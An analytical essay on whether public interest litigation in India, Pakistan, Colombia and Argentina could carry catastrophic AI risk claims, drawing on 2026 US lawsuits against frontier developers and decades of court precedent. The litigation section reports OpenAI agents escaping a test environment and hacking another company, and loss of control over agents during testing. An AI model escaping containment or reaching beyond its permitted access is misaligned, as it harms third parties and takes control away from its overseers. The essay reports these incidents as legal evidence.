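# Public interest litigation in South Asia and Latin America as a route for AI risk claims

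## What an AI risk claim would ask of these courts

Public interest litigation (PIL) is a lawsuit brought to protect the public or a disadvantaged group, not only the person who files it. In India its modern form dates from 1979, when the lawyer Kapila Hingorani read newspaper reports about prisoners in the state of Bihar and petitioned the Supreme Court on their behalf. Some of them had waited for trial longer than the longest sentence they could have received, and the court ordered releases. Courts in Pakistan and Bangladesh later began to accept similar cases, and Colombia, Argentina and other Latin American countries developed a comparable practice through fast constitutional actions that ordinary people can use. In some of these cases, judges have monitored for years whether officials followed their orders. Three rulings on climate change, Leghari in Pakistan (2015), the Amazon case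 in Colombia (2018) and Ranjitsinh in India (2024), then applied the practice to a danger that crosses borders and whose worst effects lie in the future.

Catastrophic AI risk is another danger of that sort. It is the risk that advanced AI contributes to mass death or to a lasting loss of human control, either because people misuse it or because of what the AI itself does. A terrorist might, for example, build a biological weapon with a model's help. Fears about the AI's own behaviour often concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors without humans driving each step (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has warned that although this has not happened yet, it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for and, without adequate safeguards, make control much harder to keep (Fortune, 2026).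 Nobody knows how likely the worst outcomes are, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, Swenson (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

The companies that train the most capable AI models are almost all in the United States and China. India has firms that train language models, but not at the frontier. A judge in Lahore, Delhi or Bogotá therefore has little power over the people whose decisions matter most. She might summon a local subsidiary or block a service inside the country, but she could not expect anyone to obey an order to halt a training run in California. Anyone using these courts against catastrophic AI risk would mainly have to sue their own government for doing too little about a danger from abroad.

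### Suing the developers

The developers can be sued in the United States. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court, a state trial court. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case for them.

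EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes a suit against five of the largest AI developers in the world. The nonprofits want two orders from the judge and did not ask for money. One order would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best it had on the day of filing. The other would forbid the companies to let AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones, which amounts to a ban on recursive self-improvement. Existing products could stay on the market, but a single trial judge would be stopping work on more capable systems at all five companies.

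Congress had passed no law that regulates frontier AI, so the plaintiffs needed a general statute, and they chose California's Unfair Competition Law. It covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and lawyers have used it against all manner of companies. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

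- recursive self-improvement of AI systems;
- the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence (roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work);
- the deployment of advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- the deployment of systems that hack other people's computers;
- the deployment of systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, an old legal category for harm to the health, comfort or property of a whole community. Section 17203 of the unfair competition statute suits a complaint about the future because it lets a judge issue an order against a person who only "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, before any harm has happened. The California Attorney General has relied on that section in another case.

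Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the defendants' own statements as evidence. It quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, predicting in 2015 that AI would most likely "lead to the end of the world", and Elon Musk of SpaceX comparing its development to "summoning the demon". It also cites a document for Anthropic's stock market listing, filed two days before the suit, in which the company told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs agree with these warnings, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They also cite a series of recent incidents, beginning with one in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and hacked another company.

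Executives' warnings are awkward for them as evidence, but they do not settle what a judge may do. The headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* gives the lawyers' answer as "Not So Fast." In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) accepts that the plaintiffs have good evidence of control failures but doubts that it justifies a freeze. In his view, they treat incomplete understanding of a system as having no control over it. Nobody can predict an aircraft or a medicine with complete certainty either, and society permits both because people can test, constrain and monitor them. The objection is fair, but the comparison helps the companies less than it seems to. Regulators must approve a new drug before it is sold and a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers, while no American regulator has to approve a frontier model in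 that way.

The case has barely started. Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from any defendant on 13 November, and Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026), published on 18 November, reported only the filing.

American states are suing as well. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). Eight more states sued in October over harm to ChatGPT's users, and they also want to prohibit self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models share human values. Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) reports that California's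 attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. His case concerns the July attack and OpenAI's testing practices. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

### Suing the state

The government is the plaintiff in Bonta's case, but it would be the defendant in Delhi or Bogotá, which changes most of what the claimant has to prove.

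A nonprofit that sues OpenAI must show that the company broke some law, but a citizen who sues the government over AI must show that the government has a positive duty. This is a duty to act to protect a right, not just to avoid violating it. In many countries, for example, a court would hold that officials failed to protect life if they knew a dam was cracking and did not move the people below it. A petitioner concerned about catastrophic AI risk would similarly argue that the constitution guarantees the right to life, that ministers know advanced AI may threaten it, and that they have done little or nothing.

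The petitioner's job is easier where the government has already adopted a plan, target or law on the subject, because judges are more comfortable telling ministers to keep a published commitment than telling them what to commit to. Such a commitment works somewhat like the executives' warnings in San Francisco, since the defendant has already conceded part of the argument.

The remedy would also differ. The Californian plaintiffs want the defendants to stop, whereas a petitioner in Lahore would want the government to act, for example by setting up a body to test AI systems, making companies report dangerous incidents, preparing hospitals for an engineered disease, or pressing for limits in international negotiations. Pakistan has no frontier laboratory to close. According to Fortune, Anthropic has said that it would support a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries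 stopped on the same conditions. By that reasoning, even the American government could not deal with the problem alone. A court in Islamabad could certainly make its government better prepared, but its ability to make the catastrophe itself less likely is much more doubtful.

Latin American claimants have special procedures for suits of this kind. In Colombia, any person can file a tutela, a fast constitutional action that asks any judge to protect a fundamental right. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for an operation can file one without a lawyer, and the judge must answer within ten days. Argentina, Mexico and other countries in the region have a comparable action, the amparo. In 1998 an Argentine appeals court ruled on an amparo filed by Mariela Viceconte and ordered the state to produce a vaccine against a haemorrhagic fever that threatened people across the country's farming region.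 The court held the state responsible for leaving them unprotected, even though no official had infected anyone. An AI petitioner would ask a judge for a similar ruling.

### Why a claimant would look to these courts

Standing is the right to bring a particular claim before a court. A householder has standing to sue a factory whose smoke ruined their roof, but under the traditional rule a sympathetic stranger in another city does not.

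American federal courts apply a strict version of the standing requirement. The plaintiff must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and that a court can repair. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court turned away conservationists who had seen endangered animals' habitats in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to go back "some day", because such vague plans did not show an imminent injury. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), a federal appeals court accepted that climate change was already hurting some of the young people who had sued, but dismissed the case because the judges thought it beyond their power to order the government to adopt a plan for phasing out fossil fuels and to supervise it. European Union law has a comparable obstacle. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a challenge to the Union's climate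 targets by families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji because the targets did not affect them differently from everybody else.

Catastrophic AI risk fits these rules very poorly. It threatens everyone alike, so no claimant is affected more than others. The most important injury has not happened and may never happen, and if it did, there might be no court left to hear the claim.

Even the San Francisco plaintiffs have had to work around the problem. California's courts are not bound by the federal rule, but since 2004 a private party suing under the Unfair Competition Law has had to show that it lost money or property. The four nonprofits say that the companies' conduct forced them to divert resources from other work. They probably make this claim because in 2023 the state's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss for an organisation under the same statute. A year later,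 however, the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot establish federal standing through its own spending.

Since the early 1980s, India's Supreme Court has let any member of the public acting in good faith sue over an injury to the public at large, so the fact that everyone shares the danger would not bar an AI risk claim there. In Colombia, any person can file a tutela, but the judge will want to know how the threat affects that person's own rights. Pakistan and Mexico have narrowed access to their courts, or the reach of their judges' orders, since 2024, so the two regions' reputation for easy access to courts is partly out of date.

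### Two hurdles

Even if a petitioner has standing, the judges will decide the claim only if it is justiciable, meaning that it raises a question a court may properly decide rather than one that belongs to government and parliament. A judge can rule on whether a ministry followed the law when it licensed a nuclear power station, for example, but most judges would leave it to elected politicians to choose whether the country should have nuclear power at all. A petition to enforce an existing AI safety rule would be a matter for the courts. A petition for the judges to write the rules, or to declare AI too dangerous to allow, would clearly raise a question for government and parliament, and even a court with generous rules on standing could still refuse it.

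If the petitioner won, the effect of the ruling could depend on how well the judges supervised the officials who had to carry it out. Courts in these countries have two unusual tools for making officials comply. One is the continuing mandamus, in which the court keeps a case open and issues successive orders while it checks on progress. India's Supreme Court did this in the 1990s in *Vineet Narain*, a case about bribes to politicians, and repeatedly made investigators report on their work. The other is the structural ruling, which orders several state bodies to repair a general failure of policy rather than a single wrong. Colombia's Constitutional Court issued one in 2004 after taking up the claims of more than a thousand families who had fled the country's armed conflict. It ordered the responsible agencies to rebuild the whole system of aid for displaced people.

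Both tools work on governments. A judge can use them to make a ministry draw up a plan, pay for it, and come back every few months to explain any delays. How much that would lower the risk from AI depends on how much of the risk a ministry in Islamabad or Bogotá controls, and on whether hearings every few months can keep up with companies that release new models just as often.

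## How courts widened standing and kept cases open, 1979 to 2009

Indian judges widened standing and began keeping cases open in the years after the state of emergency of June 1975 to March 1977, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi jailed thousands of opponents without trial. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that the detainees could not ask any court whether their imprisonment was lawful. Upendra Baxi, a law professor and early champion of public interest litigation, thought the judges' new interest in the poor was partly an attempt to repair the damage to their reputation.

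### Suing on behalf of other people

In India, prisoners were the first to benefit from wider standing. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a convict who objected to the torture of another man in his jail, and in 1980 it acted on a prisoner's telegram about forced handcuffing. The court described both cases in *State of Uttaranchal v Balwant Singh Chaufal* (2010), as part of a long history of public interest litigation.

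The Bihar prisoners' case of 1979 already contained much of the later method. Justice P. N. Bhagwati gave the state a set of directions on 26 February. In the Supreme Court of India's follow-up order of 9 March, *Hussainara Khatoon & Ors. vs. Home Secretary, State of Bihar, Patna* (1979), he reviewed whether officials had complied. They had not sent the year-by-year chart of prisoners he had asked for. One jail superintendent swore that his prisoners had gone before a magistrate "as and when required by the courts", and Bhagwati replied that he wanted the dates. He freed the prisoners whom Hingorani had listed as held too long and gave the state two or three weeks to supply the missing details.

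Bhagwati also held that a government could not use a lack of money to excuse slow trials, and that the court could order it to appoint more judges or build more courthouses. He put off any such order and first asked how many cases were pending in each of Bihar's criminal courts and why the old ones had taken so long, because he needed the answers to decide what the state should build.

Nobody had yet explained why an outsider had the right to bring such a case. The explanation came at the end of 1981 in *S.P. Gupta*, which concerned the transfer of judges rather than the poor. According to the extract on Supreme Court Online, the law minister had sent the states a circular asking them to get temporary judges' consent to be transferred, as part of a plan to have a third of each High Court's judges come from elsewhere. Senior lawyers sued to protect the independence of the courts. The government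 objected that the circular had not harmed the lawyers and that only the judges could complain, which was correct under the traditional rule of standing.

Seven judges heard the case, and they broadly agreed that the lawyers could sue. Bhagwati's opinion described two situations in which a stranger might bring a claim. If people suffer or face a legal wrong but cannot come to court because of poverty, disability or social disadvantage, "any member of the public can maintain an application" for them. If officials break a public duty in a way that injures the public generally, a member of the public with a sufficient interest may sue, since otherwise nobody could hold the officials to the law. In both, the person must act in good faith and not for private gain or political advantage.

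A petition about catastrophic AI risk would need the rule on general public injury, because poverty isn't what stops people from suing over a danger to everyone. The court applied a version of that rule in 1988, when the lawyer M. C. Mehta, who owned no land on the Ganges, sued over tanneries discharging waste into the river. As the judges in *Chaufal* recalled, the court held that Mehta could sue because the pollution was so widespread and indiscriminate that nobody could reasonably expect one particular person to take on the case.

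Standing always had limits. In *Janata Dal v. H.S. Chowdhary* (1992), a case about bribes in the purchase of artillery, India's Supreme Court refused to let an advocate with no stake in the matter interfere in a criminal investigation. Courts elsewhere in South Asia followed India's example at their own pace. Pakistan's chief justice took up a telegram from bonded brick workers in 1988. In *Shehla Zia* (1994), Pakistan's Supreme Court accepted a letter from residents worried about a high-voltage substation near their homes, and the case later became the region's main authority on uncertain dangers.

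### Judges who collect evidence and write rules

Being allowed to sue on behalf of poor people helps little if nobody can prove what is happening to them. The organisation Bandhua Mukti Morcha (Bonded Labour Liberation Front) wrote to Bhagwati about stone quarries in Faridabad, just outside Delhi, where it said employers were holding workers in debt bondage. In that system, a worker labours to pay off a loan at an extortionate rate, the lender makes sure the debt never ends, and the worker's children sometimes inherit it. Parliament had outlawed the practice in 1976.

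The court treated the letter as a petition and sent two lawyers as commissioners to investigate. A researcher followed to study the workers' conditions. They found air so dusty that it was difficult to breathe, workers who drank dirty water from a stream, and families living in huts of piled stones with straw roofs too low to stand under. The state of Haryana objected that a letter was not a lawsuit and that nobody had cross-examined the commissioners' witnesses.

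Bhagwati (1983), in *Bandhua Mukti Morcha vs Union Of India & Others*, relied on the text of the constitution to reject both objections. Article 32 lets people go straight to the Supreme Court by "appropriate proceedings" to enforce a fundamental right. It does not specify who must bring the proceedings or what form they must take, so in his view any proceeding that served that purpose was appropriate, even a letter. He thought the ordinary adversarial procedure, in which each side produces its own evidence and the judge acts as umpire, would defeat people who could not afford lawyers or gather documents. The court could instead appoint a commission, a body that investigates, advises or monitors, to gather the facts for them. Both sides would get its report and could dispute it in sworn statements, and the judges would decide how much of it to believe.

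Bhagwati also reasoned that the constitution's goals for decent working conditions are not enforceable in court, so judges might not be able to make a government legislate for them. But once a government has passed such laws, he held, failing to enforce them violates the workers' right to life. Haryana had mining, wage and bonded labour laws to enforce. A petitioner in a country with no law on frontier AI would have no comparable laws to rely on.

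The Supreme Court of India issued 21 directions, including one for two litres of clean water a day for each worker, and appointed a senior labour ministry official to check compliance. *Bandhua Mukti Morcha v. Union Of India* (1991), the judgment that closed the case, records the official's finding that the authorities had taken some steps but done nothing very substantial. In 1989 another investigator, Mahabir Jain, found that most of the workers the state had released had returned to the quarries and that the number in bondage had risen. The campaigners listed 3,993 bonded labourers still awaiting help, the labour ministry listed 523, and a committee that went from hut to hut settled on about 2,000. Untrained men were still handling explosives. The judges complained that Haryana had not taken their intervention "in the proper spirit", admitted that a court could not conveniently monitor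 schemes of this kind, and handed the work back to the state.

In *Vishaka & Ors. vs. State of Rajasthan & Ors* (1997), the Supreme Court of India wrote guidelines on sexual harassment at work that would bind employers until Parliament passed a law. Activists and women's groups had sued after the gang rape of a social worker in a Rajasthan village, arguing that India had no adequate law against such harassment. The court agreed. Its guidelines, which applied to every workplace, defined harassment and required employers to set up complaints committees headed by a woman, with women as at least half the members and an outsider to guard against pressure from management. Parliament passed a law in 2013.

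*Vishaka* is the obvious precedent for asking Indian judges to regulate a field where Parliament has not legislated, but it was an easier case than it looks. India had ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women, so the judges could base the rules partly on it. The government's lawyer helped draft the guidelines and consented to them. Also, almost nobody publicly defended the conduct the guidelines addressed. Rules on what an AI company must prove before it releases a model would have no such treaty behind them, and the government might object.

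### Keeping the case open

A mandamus is an order to an official to perform a legal duty, and the case ordinarily ends when the judge issues it. In *Vineet Narain & Others vs. Union of India & Another* (1997), the Indian court kept the case open instead and called this a "continuing mandamus." After arresting a suspected terrorist in 1991, investigators raided a business family and seized diaries that seemed to record huge payments to politicians and civil servants, identified by their initials. The Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), the national detective agency, then did almost nothing, and the journalist Vineet Narain and others petitioned the court in October 1993.

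The judges reasoned that simply ordering the CBI to do its job would be futile, since the people it had to investigate included its political masters. So from December 1994 they made its director report to them, and they forbade the agency to tell the prime minister how the investigation was going. They avoided directing the inquiry toward any particular person, and said they would stop supervising each investigation once the CBI filed formal charges and the trial court took over.

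The first case to bear the name had a defined task and an end point. It also shows that supervision can guarantee little about the result. The prosecutions collapsed because the courts held that the diaries were not enough to prove that anyone had been paid. The institutional orders lasted longer. The Supreme Court gave the CBI's director a minimum term of two years and struck down a rule requiring investigators to get the government's permission before investigating senior officials. Parliament wrote a similar rule into law in 2003, the court struck it down in 2014, and Parliament passed a new version in 2018. In *Centre for Public Interest Litigation versus Union of India* (2026), the judges still disagreed about what *Vineet Narain* required.

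Other cases had no obvious end point. In 1995 T. N. Godavarman Thirumulpad, a landowner in southern India, complained to the Supreme Court about illegal logging in the Nilgiri hills. In December 1996 the court held that the national forest law protected any land that fitted the dictionary meaning of a forest, whoever owned it, and stopped unapproved sawmills and tree-felling across much of the country. It later created a Central Empowered Committee to inspect sites and hear complaints, and a special Forest Bench sat regularly to hear applications. Godavarman died in 2016, and the court was still issuing orders in his case in 2025. Armin Rosencranz, an American environmental lawyer, and two colleagues argued in 2007 that the judges had in effect taken over the administration of India's forests.

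The right-to-food case ended better. In April 2001 the People's Union for Civil Liberties, an Indian rights group, sued because people in drought-stricken Rajasthan were going hungry while government warehouses held tens of millions of tonnes of grain. In November 2001 the court declared that people covered by eight existing government schemes, such as cheap grain for the poorest families and meals for schoolchildren, were legally entitled to the benefits. It did not design a food policy of its own. It ordered the states to serve cooked lunches in primary schools, which most had not been doing, and appointed two former senior civil servants as commissioners to investigate complaints and report on compliance. States missed the deadlines, and campaigners used the orders to embarrass them. The economist Farzana Afridi later compared schools in Madhya Pradesh before and after they switched from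 handing out raw grain to serving lunch, and found that attendance among girls in the first grade rose by more than ten percentage points. Parliament passed a National Food Security Act in 2013, and the court closed the case in 2017.

The different outcomes depended a lot on what the judges were supervising. A cooked lunch is easy to check, and a national campaign with members in thousands of villages did much of the checking. Bhagwati's directions on the quarries also rested on existing laws, but local officials with little interest in offending quarry owners had to enforce them, and the workers had no organisation of their own.

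Indian judges have also used supervision against private companies. They ordered industries around the Taj Mahal to stop burning coal or move away, and in *S. Jagannath* (1997) they ordered the owners of most shrimp farms on the protected coastal strip to demolish the farms within months. Unlike the developers of frontier AI, these companies were within reach of the court's officers.

### Colombia's tutela and the displaced families

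Colombia widened access to its courts in one step, with a new constitution. An elected assembly wrote it in 1991, after a presidential campaign in which gunmen murdered three candidates. Article 86 created the tutela, and the constitution also set up a Constitutional Court that can choose to review any tutela decision in the country. Colombians filed about 10,000 tutelas in 1992 and more than 340,000 in 2008, many of them over medicines and operations.

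Unlike Indian PIL, a tutela protects the rights of particular people, though someone else can file for a person who cannot. Claims about shared interests, such as clean air or public safety, normally belong in a slower procedure, the popular action. A judge may hear such a claim as a tutela if a person's own fundamental rights are threatened and the harm would be irreparable. A tutela over AI risk would have to meet both conditions.

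Because so many people filed individual claims, judges kept ordering the same agencies to fix the same failures for one person at a time. The Constitutional Court responded with a doctrine it called the "unconstitutional state of affairs". The court first used the doctrine in 1997, when local governments across the country were failing to enrol teachers in the health and pension fund. It declared that the general situation, not just the treatment of the teachers who had sued, violated the constitution, and it addressed its orders to all the responsible authorities.

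The doctrine's best-known use concerned the millions of people who had fled fighting between guerrillas, paramilitaries and the army. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-025 de 2004* (2004), a press release on the ruling, explains that the court had issued specific orders in 17 earlier judgments since 1997 without correcting the violations. The judges considered how many people the failure affected, how long the authorities had neglected their duties, whether a solution needed several agencies and much more money, and whether the courts would be overloaded if every victim sued separately. The displaced families met every test. Associations had filed some of the claims, and the full text of the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-025/04* (2004) shows that the judges accepted this because of the families' extreme vulnerability. However, they required an association to name the members it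 was acting for, and Indian courts have no such requirement.

A 1997 Colombian law already promised displaced people emergency aid, housing and help with finding work. The main problem was that the government had never paid for it. Instead of writing a new policy, the court ordered ministers to work out what the promises would cost and how they would find the money. If the government could not afford them all, it could openly scale them back, but not below a minimum that included physical safety, basic food and shelter, and schooling for children. The government had six months to bring everyone up to that minimum.

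The court then kept the case open, holding public hearings at which ministers, displaced people's organisations and UN agencies spoke, and issuing a long series of follow-up orders. *Principales decisiones*, a list published by Colombia's judicial branch, includes an August 2005 order finding that the unconstitutional state of affairs persisted. A 2008 order required 13 programmes for displaced women, and in 2009 the court created a special chamber of three judges solely to monitor this ruling.

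Two decades after the ruling, the problem has not gone away. According to Sur's *Persistencia del Estado de Cosas Inconstitucional en el caso del desplazamiento forzado*, a commission of civil society organisations found very high rates of poverty among displaced people in its fourth national survey, run in mid-2023. But armed groups kept driving people from their homes throughout the period, and the court could not control that, so a fair test is whether the state treated displaced people better than it would have without the ruling.

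### Argentina's river and its data law

Argentina amended its constitution in 1994 to let an affected person, the national ombudsman or a registered association file an amparo over collective rights such as the right to a healthy environment. The Supreme Court later applied this provision in two cases.

In 2004, Beatriz Mendoza and other people who lived or worked beside the Riachuelo, a heavily polluted river on the southern edge of Buenos Aires, sued the national government, the province, the city and 44 companies. In 2006 the Supreme Court sent their compensation claims to lower courts and kept the claim to clean up the river. It ordered the three governments to produce a joint plan and questioned them about it at public hearings. Congress created a single authority for the river basin that year. In its final ruling of July 2008, the court gave the authority a list of tasks with deadlines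 and made the authority's head personally liable to daily fines if it missed them.

The court passed day-to-day enforcement to a federal judge in the suburb of Quilmes and asked the ombudsman and several environmental groups to monitor progress. In 2012 the Supreme Court took the judge off the case after press reports that companies linked to his relatives had won clean-up contracts. It ended its own supervision in October 2024, saying that the institutions to continue the work now existed, although the river was still badly polluted.

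In *Halabi* (2009), the lawyer Ernesto Halabi filed an amparo against a recent law that required telephone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' traffic for ten years and to make interception possible. The law did not say clearly when the authorities could intercept communications. Halabi argued that it endangered his privacy and his confidential conversations with clients, though he had no evidence that anyone had spied on him. The Supreme Court agreed that the law was unconstitutional and applied its ruling to every user in the country.

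Argentina had no statute on class actions, so the judges derived the right to bring them from the constitution and set conditions. A common cause must have injured many people's rights, the claim must concern what they share, and it must be impractical for each of them to sue alone. The claimant must also define the group, represent it adequately and make sure its members know about the case. These conditions suit a challenge to a law that applies to everyone. They are harder to apply to a government that has done nothing, because creating a safety agency takes more than the one-sentence order that can strike down a law.

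### Who gained from these rulings

The best-known comparison of structural rulings is *Beyond the Courtroom* (2011) by the Colombian legal scholar César Rodríguez-Garavito. It covers three decisions of the Colombian court: a 1998 ruling on overcrowded prisons, T-025 on displacement, and a 2008 ruling on the health system. For T-025, he and his colleagues interviewed officials and activists, attended hearings, and analysed government documents and press coverage. He counted indirect effects as well as direct ones, asking for example whether newspapers had started to describe displacement as a rights violation and not only as a by-product of war.

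He found that T-025 had the most effect. Ministries that had ignored one another began to coordinate, the budget rose steeply, and displaced people's organisations gained a regular place in policy discussions. Access to health care and schools improved a good deal, but housing and incomes did not, and almost all displaced families were still poor. The prison ruling gave firm orders to build and renovate prisons within four years, but the court left monitoring to other bodies. Overcrowding persisted, and the court declared the prisons unconstitutional again in 2013.

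Rodríguez-Garavito concluded that courts achieve the most when they state the right strongly, let officials choose the means, and monitor them closely. This is plausible, but he had only three cases, which differed in more than the judges' method. Displaced people had the support of international agencies and well-organised advocates, whereas few politicians win votes by spending on prisoners. It is hard to tell how much of the difference in results was due to the monitoring.

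In *The Reality of Social Rights Enforcement* (2012), David Landau examined who benefits from social rights rulings, studying Colombia in detail and comparing it with other countries, including Brazil, Hungary, South Africa and India. He found that individual claims mostly helped the middle class, who know their rights and have the time to go to court. A tutela for an expensive drug gets the drug for one patient and leaves the health system as it was. Decisions that strike down a law also often favor the middle class. In the late 1990s the Colombian court protected homeowners from soaring mortgage payments and public employees from shrinking salaries, but few of the country's poorest people had a mortgage or a government job. Landau argued that structural rulings were more likely to reach the poor, but that courts seldom used them because they take years and bring judges into conflict with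 governments.

The distributive problem would matter less for AI, since a safeguard against an engineered epidemic protects people who have never heard of the lawsuit. His point about the demands of supervision on a court still applies. Colombia's court was able to supervise compliance with T-025 because it was popular and had chosen a cause that few people would openly oppose.

The evidence from India is less favourable to public interest litigation (PIL). In a 2009 paper on Supreme Court decisions, the World Bank economist Varun Gauri found that PIL cases made up less than 1 per cent of the court's caseload, so the common complaint that they swamp it is wrong. But he also found that people from advantaged groups had become significantly more likely to win fundamental rights claims than people from marginalised groups, the reverse of the pattern in the 1980s.

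### The case against public interest litigation

Some judges worried from the start. In 1982 the Supreme Court of India asked a larger bench to consider a set of questions about letters, including whether such informality would lead to "greater identification of the Court with the cause".

Anuj Bhuwania, an Indian legal scholar who observed PIL in the Delhi courts, makes the most thorough version of this criticism in *Courting the People* (2017). He thinks PIL was flawed in its design, whereas the usual account is that it began well and went wrong when middle-class petitioners and less sympathetic judges took it over. Once judges had set aside ordinary procedure to help quarry workers, nothing stopped them from doing the same when ruling against people like those workers.

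He points out that a judge in a PIL can start a case herself, widen it from one polluted drain to the planning of a whole city, and rely on the findings of a commissioner whom nobody has cross-examined. She can also appoint a lawyer as *amicus curiae*, an adviser to the court, and let him run the case in the petitioner's place. When the journalist Sheela Barse tried to withdraw a petition about children in jail because she was unhappy with the delays, the Supreme Court refused in 1988 and replaced her with a legal aid committee. In *Vineet Narain*, the judges made the petitioners' lawyers amici and barred everyone else from intervening.

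The people who lose from such orders may never get a hearing. Bhuwania describes Delhi cases in the 2000s in which residents' associations complained of filth or encroachment and judges ordered the demolition of slums whose inhabitants were not parties. Similarly, in 2002 the environment ministry cited the court's orders in *Godavarman* when it told the states to evict "encroachers" from forests. Many of them belonged to tribal communities that had lived there for generations, and Parliament passed a Forest Rights Act in 2006 to protect them. The essay *The Public Interest in India* argues that when the court decides who may speak as a "member of the public", it also decides which version of the public it hears.

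Defenders of PIL reply that ordinary procedure excluded the poor far more completely. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Growth of Public Interest Litigation in India* (2008), the text of a lecture, describes PIL's original purpose as redress for people too poor to go to court or unaware of their rights, and nobody has explained how a conventional lawsuit would have freed the Bihar prisoners. Defenders also say judges can repair the procedure without abolishing it. The commissioners' reports in *Bandhua Mukti Morcha* went to both sides, and courts can appoint an amicus to assist them, so they can also appoint one for absent slum dwellers.

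The charge that nobody checks the judges seems overstated for the Supreme Court, since Haryana defied it for eight years with few consequences and Parliament has reversed some of its decisions. The charge is stronger for people with no political influence, who can neither ignore an order nor get a law passed in time to stop a demolition.

India's Supreme Court has tried to discipline petitioners more than itself. Its 2010 judgment in *Chaufal*, which recounts the history of PIL at length, arose from a challenge to the appointment of a state's chief legal officer on a point the courts had settled decades earlier. The judges ordered the petitioners to pay 100,000 rupees in costs and told every High Court to adopt rules for screening out frivolous petitions. They did not require judges to hear the people a court order would affect.

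## South Asian courts and technologies of disputed danger, 1994 to 2024

The lawyers whom Bhagwati sent to the Faridabad quarries could see the dust and the dirty stream. Investigators have a harder job when experts dispute how dangerous a technology is, because the harm may be invisible or may never happen. A petition about catastrophic AI risk would raise the same problem. The closest precedents in the region are three cases in which citizens asked the Supreme Courts of Pakistan and India to act against an electricity grid station, a nuclear power plant and genetically modified crops.

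The main legal argument for acting early is the precautionary principle, the rule that scientific uncertainty is no reason to put off measures against serious or irreversible harm. Its best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the principle, if villagers suspect a new pesticide of poisoning their well, officials should not wait for a conclusive study before they act. But the principle does not specify whether they should ban the pesticide, test the water or truck in a clean supply, and the Rio version covers only "cost-effective measures".

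### A grid station in Islamabad

In January 1992, four residents of an Islamabad street wrote to the state-run Water and Power Development Authority (WAPDA) about a 132,000-volt grid station it was building on what they said was a green belt. They feared that its electromagnetic field would make people ill, especially children. Tariq Banuri of the International Union for Conservation of Nature sent their letter to the Supreme Court, which treated it as a human rights case. One question in the case was whether a government agency may endanger citizens' lives without their consent.

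The Supreme Court of Pakistan's judgment in *Ms. Shehla Zia and Ors. v. WAPDA* (1994) shows that neither side had very good evidence. The residents filed press cuttings, one of which speculated about a link between electricity and AIDS. They also had a serious epidemiological study from Sweden, which found that, among children living near high-voltage lines, those exposed to magnetic fields above 0.2 microtesla were 2.7 times as likely to develop leukaemia. But a law review article they also submitted argued that the data were too limited to justify any significant regulation of power lines. WAPDA replied that it ran similar stations in crowded parts of Lahore and other cities, and that nobody had complained, not even staff who lived on the sites. Islamabad's health director compared electricity to a candle, which people should light but not allow to burn everything around it.

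Justice Saleem Akhtar declined to decide who was right. He thought WAPDA was relying on studies two decades old, while newer research suggested a danger without proving it. He held that, given this uncertainty, the authorities should follow "the rules of prudence and precaution". He based this on the constitutional right to life, which he read as protecting people from hazards created by power stations, factories and similar installations.

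Akhtar drew support from the Rio Declaration, although Pakistan's parliament had never made it law. He accepted that it did not bind the court, but gave it persuasive weight. He also thought Pakistan could not afford its own research on such questions and should use the results of richer countries. Both points would help a petitioner in Lahore who could rely only on foreign tests of AI models and an international declaration.

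However, Pakistan needed electricity, so Akhtar thought precaution meant changing the project to "at least minimise the possible hazards" rather than cancelling it. With the consent of both sides, the court appointed National Engineering Services Pakistan (NESPAK), a state-owned engineering firm, to report on the danger within four weeks. It also ordered WAPDA to advertise all future grid stations and power lines, invite objections and hold public hearings. The judges suggested that the government set up a commission of independent scientists to approve such projects, because nobody outside WAPDA and its ministry was checking them.

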